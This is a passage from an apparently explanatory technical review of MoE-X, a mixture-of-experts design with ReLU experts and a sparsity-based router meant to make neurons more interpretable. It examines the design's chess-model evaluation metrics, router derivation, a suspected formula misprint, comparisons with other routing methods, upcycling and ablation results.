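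It is unclear whether Yang and colleagues did the same. They say they use the metrics of Karvonen and colleagues, but their definitions don't mention excluding starting squares or using only positions with White to move. They may have kept both restrictions if they reused the published evaluation code. Some of their comparison models have reconstruction scores below 0.4, which would be surprising if counting the early pieces made 0.52 easy to reach. This is only weak evidence that they excluded starting squares, since the neurons of a sixth layer may not track the move number as clearly as the features of a first-layer SAE. Until this is settled, it is safer to compare their models with each other than with the 0.85 in the table above.

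#### Clues in the notation

Even an accurate detector may respond to the text rather than the position. Chess notation marks a check with a "+", and SAE features on the same kind of model detect check with an F1 score of 1.00. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when researchers removed the "+" from transcripts in which White was in check, almost none of the features that had predicted check well were active, and the model had almost a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that left White in check.

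The comparison with an untrained model does not reveal this kind of shortcut. The untrained model's coverage for check was only 0.13, presumably because a model has to learn to carry the "+" forward to the place where researchers read the activations. The piece properties could have similar shortcuts. A knight usually reaches f3 through the move "Nf3", so a neuron that responds to that text earlier in the game could score well even if it stays active after the knight leaves f3. Removing or altering the clue, as in the check experiment, is a better test than the F1 score of what a neuron responds to.

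#### Concepts outside the list

A neuron that perfectly detects something outside the 768 properties contributes nothing to either score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on researchers' ideas of what the model should represent. They found SAE features that seem to detect a rook's threat to a queen anywhere on the board. Such a feature may be more useful for explaining a move than a detector for one pawn.

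Karvonen and colleagues analysed the vector that passes from one block to the next, which carries information from all earlier layers. Yang and colleagues instead score the hidden neurons of one MLP layer, which need to represent only what that layer uses. A low score might mean that the neurons are polysemantic, or that the layer doesn't use some facts about the board. A linear probe on the hidden neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

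### Making the layer wider

Before designing MoE-X, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary eight-layer chess models with different MLP sizes. They measured coverage in the hidden layer of the sixth MLP because board reconstruction improved up to the sixth layer and then declined.

The number of hidden neurons is $D = \alpha d$, where $d$ is the length of the token's vector and $\alpha$ is the hidden-layer multiplier. One series keeps the multiplier at 4 and increases $d$, while the other keeps $d$ at 512 and increases the multiplier. The sizes in the last column come from counting four $d \times d$ attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each of the eight layers.

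| Vector length $d$ | Multiplier $\alpha$ | Hidden neurons $D$ | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.4 million |
| 128 | 4 | 512 | 1.6 million |
| 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 6.3 million |
| 512 | 2 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 512 | 4 | 2,048 | 25 million |
| 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 42 million |
| 512 | 16 | 8,192 | 75 million |

Coverage increased in both series. The widest model reached 0.53, above the 0.45 that Yang and colleagues measured for an SAE with 4,096 features. They concluded that width makes neurons more interpretable, and that increasing the multiplier is a better way to add width than increasing $d$.

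The first conclusion is plausible, and part of it follows from the number of neurons. A layer with 256 neurons cannot have a separate detector for each of 768 properties, while a layer with 8,192 can, with most of its neurons left over. But the wider models also have more weights, so they may represent the board more accurately, and they offer more neurons to choose from. Probe scores would show how accurately each model represents the board. To control for the number of candidates, one could score random subsets of equal size from each layer, for example 1,024 neurons at a time.

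The second conclusion has less support. The series that increases $d$ ends at 25 million weights, the size of only the second model in the series that increases the multiplier. No model with a larger $d$ is similar in size to the two widest models, so the comparison relies mostly on trends at different scales. The two models with 1,024 neurons would allow a comparison at equal width, but Yang and colleagues compare the series by model size.

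The score of 0.53 is also hard to reconcile with their main experiment, where an ordinary GELU model with 4,096 neurons has a coverage of 0.356 and MoE-X has 0.428. If the numbers are comparable, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons beats MoE-X, whose wide code has twice as many neurons. MoE-X would still use less computation per token, but widening the dense layer would have improved coverage more than using a mixture did. Differences in training could also explain the gap, because Yang and colleagues found that coverage keeps rising after the model's prediction error levels off.

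In their introduction, Yang and colleagues say that wide and sparse layers increase F1 by 25% "for chess move prediction". Coverage measures how well neurons detect pieces on squares, so the figure does not mean that the models predict moves better.

### Making the activations sparser

The second study varied how many neurons are active. Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in some models and with a top-k activation in others. A top-k activation keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so choosing $k$ sets the L0 norm directly. They also tried penalizing the size of the activations, as in SAE training, but this barely reduced the number of active neurons and was hard to tune.

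Sparser activations usually improved coverage, and the gains were greater in larger models. One exception was the dense ReLU model in the main comparison, which had lower coverage than the GELU model of the same width. The sparsest models were not always the best, and Yang and colleagues found it difficult to identify the best level of sparsity.

With this score, there should be a limit to how sparse the layer can usefully be. Suppose a position has 24 pieces to detect, each active neuron stands for one piece, and a top-k activation allows only 12 active neurons. At least half of the pieces then go undetected. If such positions are typical, the detectors have an average recall of at most 0.5, and a detector with that recall has an F1 score of at most 0.67, even with no false positives. The layer also needs active neurons for anything else it computes, such as which moves are legal. Neurons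 could stand for whole configurations of pieces to get around the limit, but that would lower coverage too.

Results on SAEs are consistent with this. Karvonen and colleagues got their best scores at intermediate sparsity, where activating more features would do little to improve reconstruction of the activations. According to Shi and colleagues, other researchers found that SAEs with too few active features tend to merge correlated concepts into one feature, while those with too many learn other kinds of mixtures. The right number depends on how many concepts are present at once, which is roughly known for the pieces on a chessboard but not for an English sentence.

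The study therefore supports trying several levels of sparsity and measuring the result, rather than making the L0 norm as small as possible. It covers only dense layers, where every neuron is available for every token.

### Does superposition explain the results?

Yang and colleagues suggest that wide and sparse layers are more interpretable because they reduce superposition, with less need for concepts to share neurons and fewer concepts interfering at a time.

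The chess experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. Coverage measures whether some neuron matches a property, not how many concepts the layer represents or whether their directions overlap. A wider layer could score higher because it represents more about the board or because it has more neurons that could match a property. Spare width also does not guarantee monosemantic neurons. In simple models that Shi and colleagues describe, several concepts start out closest to the same neuron by chance. Noise during training or a pressure towards sparse activations can then keep them there, so a sparsity penalty can help preserve the polysemantic neurons it is meant to prevent.

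The toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues allow a more direct test, because the concepts and their directions are known. In one set of experiments, they gave the network two or three features and added experts while running only one at a time. Total capacity therefore grew while the active part stayed the same size, as it does when one turns a dense layer into a mixture of experts. Superposition generally decreased. With two features and one hidden dimension per expert, the dense network dropped the less important feature when features were often present, while the mixture kept it to a much greater extent. This supports the idea that extra width reduces the need for features to share dimensions, though only for networks with very few features.

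In the larger comparison, splitting the same capacity among more experts reduced superposition. Each network had 20 hidden dimensions for 100 features, and the mixtures ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the active share was always 20 to 25%. The differences between the mixtures must therefore come mainly from the finer division into experts, and the comparison is only limited evidence about the effect of sparsity. MoE-X, with its eight large experts, has a coarse division by comparison.

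The toy networks also can't show whether features would align with neurons, because their hidden layers have no activation function. Each expert multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ to get the hidden values, then multiplies those by the transpose $W^\top$ to return to the input's dimensions, with a ReLU only at the output. Rotating the hidden values replaces $W$ with $RW$, which leaves the output unchanged because $(RW)^\top RW = W^\top W$ for any rotation $R$. The loss therefore doesn't favor putting a feature on one neuron over spreading it across several. The exception is an expert with a single hidden dimension, which has only one neuron.

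Superposition persisted inside the experts. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, and counted the features that each expert stored without overlap. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had none and 387 had one, and the average across all experts was about 0.7. When they initialised the router so that each expert began with its own set of features, the average rose to about 1.0, although a ten-dimensional expert has room for ten such features. Routing separated the features of different experts but left most of the overlap within each expert, so MoE-X has to rely on its ReLU neurons, and on how the router affects them during training, to separate concepts inside an expert.

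## Routing tokens to the experts expected to be sparsest

MoE-X's router has to find the experts that will have the fewest active neurons for each token. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of active neurons from the averages and variances of each expert's encoder weights, so the router needs no weights of its own. The simplest method would be to run every expert's encoder and count the positive results, but that would lose much of the computation that a mixture saves.

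### Estimating the number of active neurons

The router needs the number of an expert's $D$ neurons that have a positive input, since ReLU outputs zero for the rest. The input of neuron $m$ is $h_m = \sum_i w_{m,i}\,x_i$, where $w_{m,i}$ is the encoder weight in row $m$ and column $i$.

Yang and colleagues treat the $D$ weights in column $i$ as independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Every column has its own mean and variance. For a given token, $h_m$ is then a sum of independent normal variables, each multiplied by a fixed number $x_i$. The multiplication scales the mean by $x_i$ and the variance by $x_i^2$, and both add up over the columns:

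$$h_m \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_h, \sigma_h^2), \qquad \mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

A normal variable with this mean and variance is positive with probability $\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, where $\Phi$ is the same function as in GELU. The probability is the same for all $D$ neurons, so the expected number of active ones is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0 = D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

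If the ratio $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ is zero, half the neurons should be active. The more negative it is, the sparser the expert.

### From the estimate to the gate

The router needs a score that is high when the expected count is low. Yang and colleagues use

$$s_j = -\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_h^{(j)}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_h^{(j)}}\right), \qquad \omega = \text{Softmax}(\text{TopK}(s))$$

The error function, erf, is a rescaled version of $\Phi$, with $\Phi(r) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \text{erf}(r/\sqrt2)\right)$. This identity is exact, although Yang and colleagues call it an approximation. The score is therefore $1 - 2\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, which ranges from 1 for an expert with no active neurons to −1 for one with all neurons active.

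Suppose a token has $x = (1, 2)$ and a layer has three experts with 2,048 neurons each. Each expert's weights have a standard deviation of 0.6 in the first column and 0.4 in the second, so $\sigma_h^2 = 0.36 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 4 = 1$. The experts differ only in their column means.

| Expert | Column means | $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ | Expected active neurons | Score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.35, −0.70 | −1.75 | 82 (4%) | 0.92 | 0.53 |
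| B | −0.28, −0.50 | −1.28 | 205 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.20, −0.10 | 0 | 1,024 (50%) | 0 | 0 |

Expert A is about as sparse as a real MoE-X expert. MoE-X has 166 active neurons per token across the two chosen experts, an average of 83 each.

A has less than half as many active neurons as B, yet their gates are almost equal. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so with two experts each gate lies between $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$ and 0.88. The range is usually much narrower. If at most 10% of the neurons in each chosen expert are active, both scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and the gates between 0.45 and 0.55. An ordinary router's scores are unbounded, so it can give one expert nearly all the weight.

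A nearly constant gate makes the wide code easier to interpret. As long as the router keeps choosing an expert, the entry for each of that expert's neurons is about half the neuron's raw activation, and it depends on the token much as a neuron's activation in an ordinary MLP does. But the model also loses a way to scale down an expert's output when it is unhelpful, so the expert's own neurons have to learn to produce low activations in those cases.

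### Computing cost

Computing the column means and variances takes one pass through the encoders, about $MDd$ operations for $M$ experts. Each token then needs two inner products per expert, one between $x$ and the means and one between the squared entries of $x$ and the variances. For $N$ tokens the total is $O((N+D)Md)$, compared with $O(NMd)$ for an ordinary router and $O(NMDd)$ for counting the active neurons exactly.

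The chess model trained on batches of 100 games of up to 1,023 characters, or about 102,000 tokens. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and $d = 512$, one layer's router needs about 8 million multiplications for each set of column statistics and 840 million for the inner products. An ordinary router would need 420 million, and an exact count would need 860 billion.

The statistics change at every training step, but after training one can compute them once and store them. Storing them matters when a model generates text one token at a time, because recomputing them for each token would mean reading all eight encoders, which contain twice as many weights as the two experts the layer runs.

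### An error in the printed formula

The preprint's instructions for implementing the router do not match its derivation. In the instructions, $\sigma^{(j)}$ is the average squared deviation of the weights in each column, and $\sigma_h^{(j)}$ is the inner product of $\sigma^{(j)}$ with the squared entries of $x$. This makes $\sigma_h^{(j)}$ the variance $\sigma_h^2$, but the gate formula uses it where the standard deviation belongs. The instructions also subtract $\mu_h$, a single number that depends on the token, where they should subtract the column means.

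Dividing by the variance makes the score depend on the length of the token's vector. If $x$ doubles to (2, 4), expert A has $\mu_h = -3.5$ and $\sigma_h = 2$. Doubling the vector does not change which neurons are active, and the correct ratio, $\mu_h/\sigma_h$, is still −1.75. The printed formula gives −3.5/4 = −0.875 and predicts 391 active neurons instead of 82. Transformers normally rescale each token's vector before the MLP layer, which limits this problem.

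The printed formula can also rank experts wrongly for a single token, because it favours experts whose neurons have similar inputs. For example, an expert with $\mu_h = -0.6$ and $\sigma_h = 0.5$ has a correct ratio of −1.2, which means 236 active neurons. The printed formula gives −2.4 and ranks this expert ahead of expert A, which has only 82 active neurons.

This may be only a misprint, and the released files do not settle the question. Yang's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, adamdad, has several chess models, including *nanogpt_moe_relu_chess*, *nanogpt_moe1-8_relu_prob_chess* and *nanogpt_moe_minentropy_chess*. The "prob" in the second name may refer to the probability-based router, and the third name suggests that Yang also tried a router based on entropy. Each repository contains a short configuration file and a 573 MB weights file, the right size for the chess architecture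 at four bytes per weight, but no model code. One could run the weights with both versions of the formula and compare the prediction errors, since a model should predict best with the router it was trained with. Anyone building a new model should follow the derivation and take the square root.

### How well the estimate fits trained experts

Yang and colleagues compared the scores with the true number of active neurons in each expert over 5,000 sentences and found a correlation stronger than −0.95. They say that their router consistently selects sparser experts, whereas a standard router's scores are often a poor guide to sparsity. This is good evidence that the estimate is useful, but the correlation shows only that the predicted counts rise and fall with the true ones, not that they are accurate. The paper also does not report how often the router finds the two sparsest experts for a token,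 which is the choice it has to make.

The estimate's mean is correct for any weights, because the average input of an expert's neurons always equals the average encoder row times $x$. The variance formula holds only if the columns are uncorrelated, and in a trained expert they are not, because a neuron's row matches a pattern that extends over many coordinates. Suppose the weights in two columns both have a standard deviation of 1 and are always equal. The inputs then have a variance of 4 for the token (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), but the formula gives 2 in both cases. Storing all the correlations between columns would correct the variance, but using them would take $d^2$ multiplications per token and expert. In the chess model, that is a quarter of the multiplications needed to run the expert's encoder.

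The inputs also need not follow a normal distribution. For example, 2,000 of an expert's neurons could have an input of −0.1 and the other 48 an input of about 4.17. This is close to ideal for interpretability, because a few neurons are strongly active and the rest are inactive. But the average input is zero, so the router estimates 1,024 active neurons and gives the expert a score of 0. The router can also underestimate the number of active neurons. If 1,536 neurons have an input of −1 and 512 have a tiny positive one, the ratio is about −1.73, and the router estimates 85 active neurons instead of 512.

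The second kind of error, choosing a dense expert, is limited. By Cantelli's inequality, a distribution of any shape whose mean lies $r$ standard deviations below zero has at most $1/(1+r^2)$ of its values above zero. A ratio of −1.75 therefore guarantees at most 504 active neurons, provided the variance is correct. There is no such guarantee in the other direction, so the router is more likely to overlook a very sparse expert than to choose a very dense one.

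The assumptions fit best at the start of training from scratch, when the weights are independent random numbers, but the estimate is almost useless at that point. With 2,048 neurons and weights that average zero, the ratio typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so every expert should have 1,024 active neurons, give or take 18. A ratio of −1.75, about 80 times as large in magnitude, can arise only if training gives an expert's neurons a shared component in their weights.

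### A linear router tied to the experts

That shared component explains what the router does. Let $\mu$ be an expert's average encoder row and $\delta_m$ the difference between row $m$ and the average. The input of neuron $m$ is then

$$h_m = \mu \cdot x + \delta_m \cdot x$$

The first term is the same for all neurons in the expert. When it is negative, its magnitude acts as a threshold, and neuron $m$ is active only if its individual part, $\delta_m \cdot x$, exceeds that threshold. The router sends the token to the experts with the highest thresholds relative to the spread of the individual parts.

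If the spread is similar across experts, the ranking depends only on $-\mu^{(j)} \cdot x$. An ordinary linear router would rank the experts the same way if its row for expert $j$ were $-\mu^{(j)}$, the negative of that expert's average encoder row. The average row can point in any direction, so the model can still learn many ways to divide up tokens, but it can't change where tokens go without also changing the thresholds inside the experts.

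Doing without separate router weights is probably not a problem in itself. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes models that use some entries of each token's vector directly as expert scores. On several tasks, these models were competitive with models that had a learned router. Random routing was worse, so the choice of expert needs to depend on the token.

Reversing the sign is more unusual. According to *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), training tends to align an ordinary router with its experts. When a token goes to an expert, the router's row for that expert and the expert's input weights both receive updates proportional to $x$, so over time they accumulate the same history of tokens. In MoE-X, a token that aligns with an expert's average row is less likely to go to that expert. A few neurons can still learn to respond strongly to the token without causing the router to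 send it elsewhere, because if 82 of 2,048 rows each move a certain distance towards $x$, the average row moves only 4% as far.

Because the router is tied to the experts, its estimate must include any encoder biases they have, for example by treating the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Tying them also means that all experts in an upcycled MoE-X model would initially score equally for every token, since exact copies of a dense MLP have the same column statistics. An ordinary router avoids this because its starting weights are random. In MoE-X, the copies would have to be made different, by adding noise or in some other way, and Yang and colleagues don't describe how they made the copies differ.

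### Can an expert with few active neurons be useful?

An expert may have few active neurons because it responds precisely to the token, or because the token has nothing to do with what it has learned. Suppose one expert has mostly German neurons and another has mostly French ones. On a German word, the German expert might have 150 active neurons and the French expert 20, so the router would choose the French expert. In the extreme case, an expert whose neurons never activate would get the highest possible score, even though it outputs zero for every token.

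The score depends only on how few of an expert's neurons respond to the current token, although Yang and colleagues, in a summary for general readers, describe the chosen experts as "very selective about what they respond to". A selective expert on the wrong subject would score as well as one on the right subject.

Ordinary routers instead tend to select experts with larger outputs, though the tendency can be weak. Lo and Huang (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, found that the routers in three popular models usually do this. In the baseline model of *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026), however, the rank correlation between router scores and the size of the experts' outputs was only 0.12.

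Under the router's assumptions, sparser experts also have weaker activations, although in general a sparse expert can produce a large output if a few of its neurons are strongly active. In the worked example, the L2 norm of the activations after ReLU (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 4.9 for expert A, 9.0 for B and 32 for C.

The best answer to the objection is that experts learn from the tokens they receive. If German words go to a certain expert, prediction errors on those words will train it in German, whatever the reason they went there. The expert's average row can point away from German text while some of its neurons respond strongly to particular German words. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2025) tests how far this learning can go by including a comparison model that assigns tokens by a fixed rule, regardless of what the experts can do. Its average accuracy on seven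 tasks was 38.8%, compared with 38.2% for a dense model and 39.7% for a mixture with an ordinary learned router. These differences are small, but they suggest that experts can become useful even under an arbitrary assignment, and that a good assignment is better.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that routing regularizes the experts towards sparsity. The score depends on the encoder weights, so when the gradient through the gate raises an expert's gate, it also changes those weights to make the expert's activations sparser.

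That is only half of the effect. Two gates that sum to one can't both rise. If $L$ is the prediction loss and $y$ the layer's output, the gradients for the scores of experts A and B are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_A} = \omega_A\,\omega_B\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot (f_A - f_B) = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_B}$$

When A's output is more helpful than B's, training raises A's score and lowers B's, which makes A sparser and B denser on similar tokens. The gate's gradient therefore does not favour sparsity overall. It links sparsity to usefulness, which is a better answer to the objection than general regularization would be. (The router does reduce the number of active neurons, from about 313 to 166, but choosing the sparsest experts would lower the count even without this gradient.)

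Experts that the router leaves out receive no gradient from the prediction loss, so the model gets no signal that one of them would have done better. If the model runs only one expert per token, as in some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the gate is always 1 and the prediction loss sends no gradient to the router's score. The gradient also shrinks as experts become sparser. The score's sensitivity to the ratio $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ is about 22% as large at −1.75 as at zero, and 1% as large at −3, where an expert has about three active neurons. An expert with almost no active neurons would therefore be slow to recover, although a load-balancing loss that spreads tokens across experts can help by acting on the same weights.

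Yang and colleagues report how the router changes interpretability, but not how it changes prediction loss when everything else stays the same. That comparison would test the objection directly. Another test would be to send tokens to randomly chosen experts in the trained model and measure how much the loss rises. If it barely changed, the router would not be matching tokens with experts that can handle them.

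### Applying ReLU to the router

ReMoE also combines ReLU with a mixture of experts, but it applies the function to the router's scores instead of the experts' neurons. The gates are simply

$$\omega = \text{ReLU}(W_g x)$$

An expert runs on a token if its score is positive, and the score is also its gate. The router applies no softmax and does not fix the number of experts per token, so one token may use one expert and another may use three.

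ReLU routing is meant to remove the jumps in the layer's output that top-k selection causes when two experts are almost tied. An expert's gate shrinks to zero before the expert switches off, so the output changes continuously.

Without a constraint, the model would use too many experts, because more experts give it more capacity. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the size of the gates. After each training step, they multiply its strength by 1.2 if too many experts were active and divide it by 1.2 if too few were. In a model with eight experts and a target of one per token, the share of inactive experts stayed at 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The penalty is weak for roughly the first 100 steps, so most experts run, but this adds little compute to a run of 60,000 steps.

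ReMoE had a lower prediction loss than an ordinary mixture at all three sizes that Wang and colleagues tested. Its loss was 1.921 against 1.936 with 182 million active parameters, and 1.715 against 1.730 with 978 million. They trained the ordinary mixtures for extra steps to offset the extra compute ReMoE uses at the start of training.

These gains are in prediction, not in how readable the neurons are. ReMoE's experts use SwiGLU, a gated activation function that produces almost no exact zeros, so the neurons inside each active expert remain dense. A designer could still combine ReMoE's router with ReLU experts. Entries in the wide code would then fade to zero before their expert switched off, which would remove the sudden jumps. But the gates would vary much more than MoE-X's do, and anyone interpreting a neuron would have to account for that variation.

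### Choosing experts by the size of their activations

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, also remove the separate router, because it must predict what each expert can do without access to the expert's weights. Their reasoning for choosing experts is nearly the reverse of Yang and colleagues'. They argue that an expert that can handle a token should respond strongly to it, so the token should go to the experts with the largest internal activations.

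They first tried this on two already trained models, without retraining them. They removed the routers, ran every expert up to a chosen point, ranked the experts by the L2 norm of their activations there, and let only the top ones continue. Activation size was a good guide to an expert's competence in Mixtral 8×7B, which scored 66.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the experts were ranked at the best point, compared with 70.4% with its router. It was a poor guide in Phi-3.5-MoE, whose score fell from 78.2% to at most 38.0%, when guessing would give 25%.

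Lv and colleagues then trained models to select experts this way from the start. To save computation, they split one of each expert's input matrices into two smaller ones. Every expert compresses the token's vector with the first matrix, and only the experts with the largest compressed vectors use the second. In models with 732 million parameters and two of eight experts active, the best version averaged 44.5% on eight tasks, compared with 43.7% for an ordinary mixture. Every version they tried beat the ordinary mixture, but by less than a percentage point, and many of the individual scores were close to chance.

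This method and MoE-X's are not exact opposites, because Lv and colleagues measure the norm before the activation function, where a large negative number counts as much as a large positive one. In the worked example, the norm of the neurons' inputs would be about 91 for expert A, 74 for B and 45 for C. The method would therefore choose A and B, the same two experts as MoE-X, since A's inputs are large but mostly negative. After ReLU, the order reverses, so a comparison of the two principles should measure the norm after the activation function.

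MoE-X's router needs much less computation than Autonomy-of-Experts. It uses two numbers per input dimension for each expert, while Autonomy-of-Experts multiplies each token's vector by a whole matrix for every expert, including those it then rejects. With eight experts, Lv and colleagues still reached up to 97% of an ordinary mixture's speed, but the overhead grows with the number of unused experts. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that an Autonomy-of-Experts model with 3 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer took 1.6 times as many training hours as an ordinary mixture and 1.3 times as much memory. With 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, it required too many resources to train.

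Their less computationally demanding alternative keeps the ordinary router and treats each of its rows as a typical token for the corresponding expert. During training, they add a little noise to these rows and feed them through all the experts. A penalty applies whenever an expert responds more strongly to another expert's row than to its own, or more strongly than that other expert does. This added less than 1% overhead to training and raised the 15-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.5% to 64.6%. In a model with ReLU experts, the same technique could make an ordinary router reflect the experts' abilities without rewarding inactivity.

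*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines activation norms with ReMoE's use of ReLU. Each expert has a learned threshold and contributes only if its weighted norm exceeds that threshold, so the number of active experts can vary from token to token. The method uses no separate router, top-k selection or softmax.

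## Training the model and finding what each choice contributes

The chess version of MoE-X is a conventional small transformer apart from its router. It has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and token vectors of 512 entries. Each MLP layer has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, and two experts run for each token. The model has about 143 million weights and uses about 42 million per token.

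Yang and colleagues trained on 99% of a set of 16 million Lichess games and kept the rest for validation. Each training step used 100 games. They used AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, and raised the learning rate to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps before lowering it along a cosine curve. They gave the load-balancing loss, which spreads tokens over the experts, a weight of 0.001. They ran all the experiments on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs.

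The length of training is unclear. Yang and colleagues give 60,000 steps and a final learning rate of 0.0001 in their main text, but 600,000 steps and 0.00003 in an appendix. At 100 games per step, 60,000 steps would use 6 million games, less than half of the training set, while 600,000 steps would use 60 million, or almost four passes through it. This matters for reproducing the scores, because coverage keeps rising after the prediction loss has levelled off.

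### Starting from a dense model

Yang and colleagues trained the final model by upcycling, which starts from a trained dense model instead of random weights, copies each MLP layer once for every expert, and continues training. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) to save computation. Their upcycled models clearly outperformed the dense originals after additional training that used about half as much computation as the original run.

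The gates sum to one, so a layer of identical experts computes exactly what the dense layer did: $\sum_j \omega_j f(x) = f(x)$. The new model therefore starts with the same predictions as the old one if the experts keep its activation function. If the dense model used GELU, switching to ReLU experts changes the predictions, and further training has to correct the difference. Yang and colleagues don't say which activation function their starting model used.

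They used upcycling to compensate for each expert getting less training than a dense layer. If $k$ of $M$ experts run for each token, an expert trains on average on only $k/M$ of the tokens that a dense layer does. With two of eight, 60,000 steps give each expert about as many tokens as a dense layer sees in 15,000. To see how much this matters, they compared four ways of training.

| Training | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
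|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, upcycled | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Trained from scratch, MoE-X reconstructs boards slightly worse than the dense model that trained longer, although its coverage is a little better. Its large advantage in reconstruction appears only with upcycling, which adds 0.183. Yang and colleagues believe the architecture needs well-trained experts to perform well, and they may be right. But an upcycled model has also had more training in total, counting the dense run, and they don't report a from-scratch model trained for as long as both stages combined, so one can't separate the benefit of the dense starting point from the benefit of more training.

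Results on prediction suggest that a dense start helps most when the training budget is small. According to *OLMoE* (2024), models trained from scratch caught up with Komatsuzaki and colleagues' upcycled models after using 120% of the dense model's training compute. OLMoE's developers tried upcycling for their own open model and decided against it. They suspected that weights well tuned for a dense model leave less room for exploration, and they noted that an upcycled model has to keep some of the dense model's design choices. It is unknown whether interpretability scores follow the same pattern.

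The width of the dense model in the table's first row is unclear. The same two scores appear in the main comparison for a dense model with 4,096 neurons per layer, but Yang and colleagues describe the model in these training experiments as having 2,048. adamdad's dense checkpoint in *nanogpt_chess* is 103 MB, which is consistent with 2,048 neurons. That width is right for copying into MoE-X's experts, but a baseline of that width would use about 25 million weights per token, compared with 42 million for MoE-X.

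### Making the copies differ

Identical experts are a problem for any upcycled mixture. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a paper on a family of multilingual models, explains that exact copies start with identical gradients and struggle to specialise.

In MoE-X, the router would also give exact copies of an expert equal scores. If the software breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered experts, experts 1 and 2 process every token, each with a gate of one half, and the prediction loss gives them identical gradients. This loss therefore makes them differ from the other six experts but not from each other. The load-balancing loss could separate them, since it counts only one expert as a token's first choice, but relying on this would be risky.

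The simplest remedy is to add random noise to each copy. In MoE-X the noise mostly averages out when the router computes an expert's column means over 2,048 rows. Noise a tenth as large as the spread of the weights changes the ratio $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ by only about 0.002, but that is enough to break the ties. A stronger remedy, Drop-Upcycling, replaces some of each expert's weights with new random ones, which erases some of what the dense model had learned. *DivMoE* (2026) instead builds its experts from several dense models, each trained further on a different domain.

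Yang and colleagues found that at least some of their experts diverged. They plotted the encoder rows of the trained chess model with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other on a plane, and the rows of four of the eight experts formed clusters.

### What ReLU and the router each add

The main ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a design to see what each contributes, covers all four combinations of expert and router.

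| Experts | Router | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Sparsity | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Sparsity | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for nearly all of the gain in reconstruction (0.095 of 0.106). Adding the sparsity router raises each score by about 0.01 with ReLU experts but lowers coverage by 0.020 with GELU experts. Coverage is nearly the same in the first and last rows, so the redesign mainly gives the layer more high-precision detectors and barely improves the best single detector of each piece.

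Yang and colleagues report one score per combination and don't report how much scores vary across random seeds. If repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The router's gains would then be well within the noise, while ReLU's effect on reconstruction would be almost seven times that standard deviation. Three runs of each combination would probably show whether the router helps.

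In Yang and colleagues' dense chess model, by contrast, ReLU lowered reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581.

The first row also may not be a fair baseline. It has the same scores as the Switch Transformer in the main comparison, so it is presumably the same model, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they upcycled it. The ablation is a fair test if they did. If they trained it from scratch, it should be compared with the from-scratch MoE-X, which scores lower than it on both measures (0.398 and 0.657). The redesign would then have made the neurons less interpretable by these scores, and upcycling would explain the improvement.

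The effect on the number of active neurons is clearer. Of the 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts, about 4,091 are active with GELU, 313 with ReLU and an ordinary router, and 166 with ReLU and the sparsity router. ReLU cuts the number by a factor of 13, and the sparsity router then roughly halves it. The second reduction makes each token easier to explain because there are fewer neurons to examine, even if the neurons themselves are no easier to interpret. But it improved reconstruction by only 0.011, which is consistent with the dense experiments, where the sparsest models were not always the best.

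A penalty on activation size might achieve the same cut without a special router. Yang and colleagues found such a penalty ineffective in their dense models, but Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) had more success at a much larger scale in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They trained dense models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer on 30 billion tokens.

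| Activation function | Active neurons | Prediction loss | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

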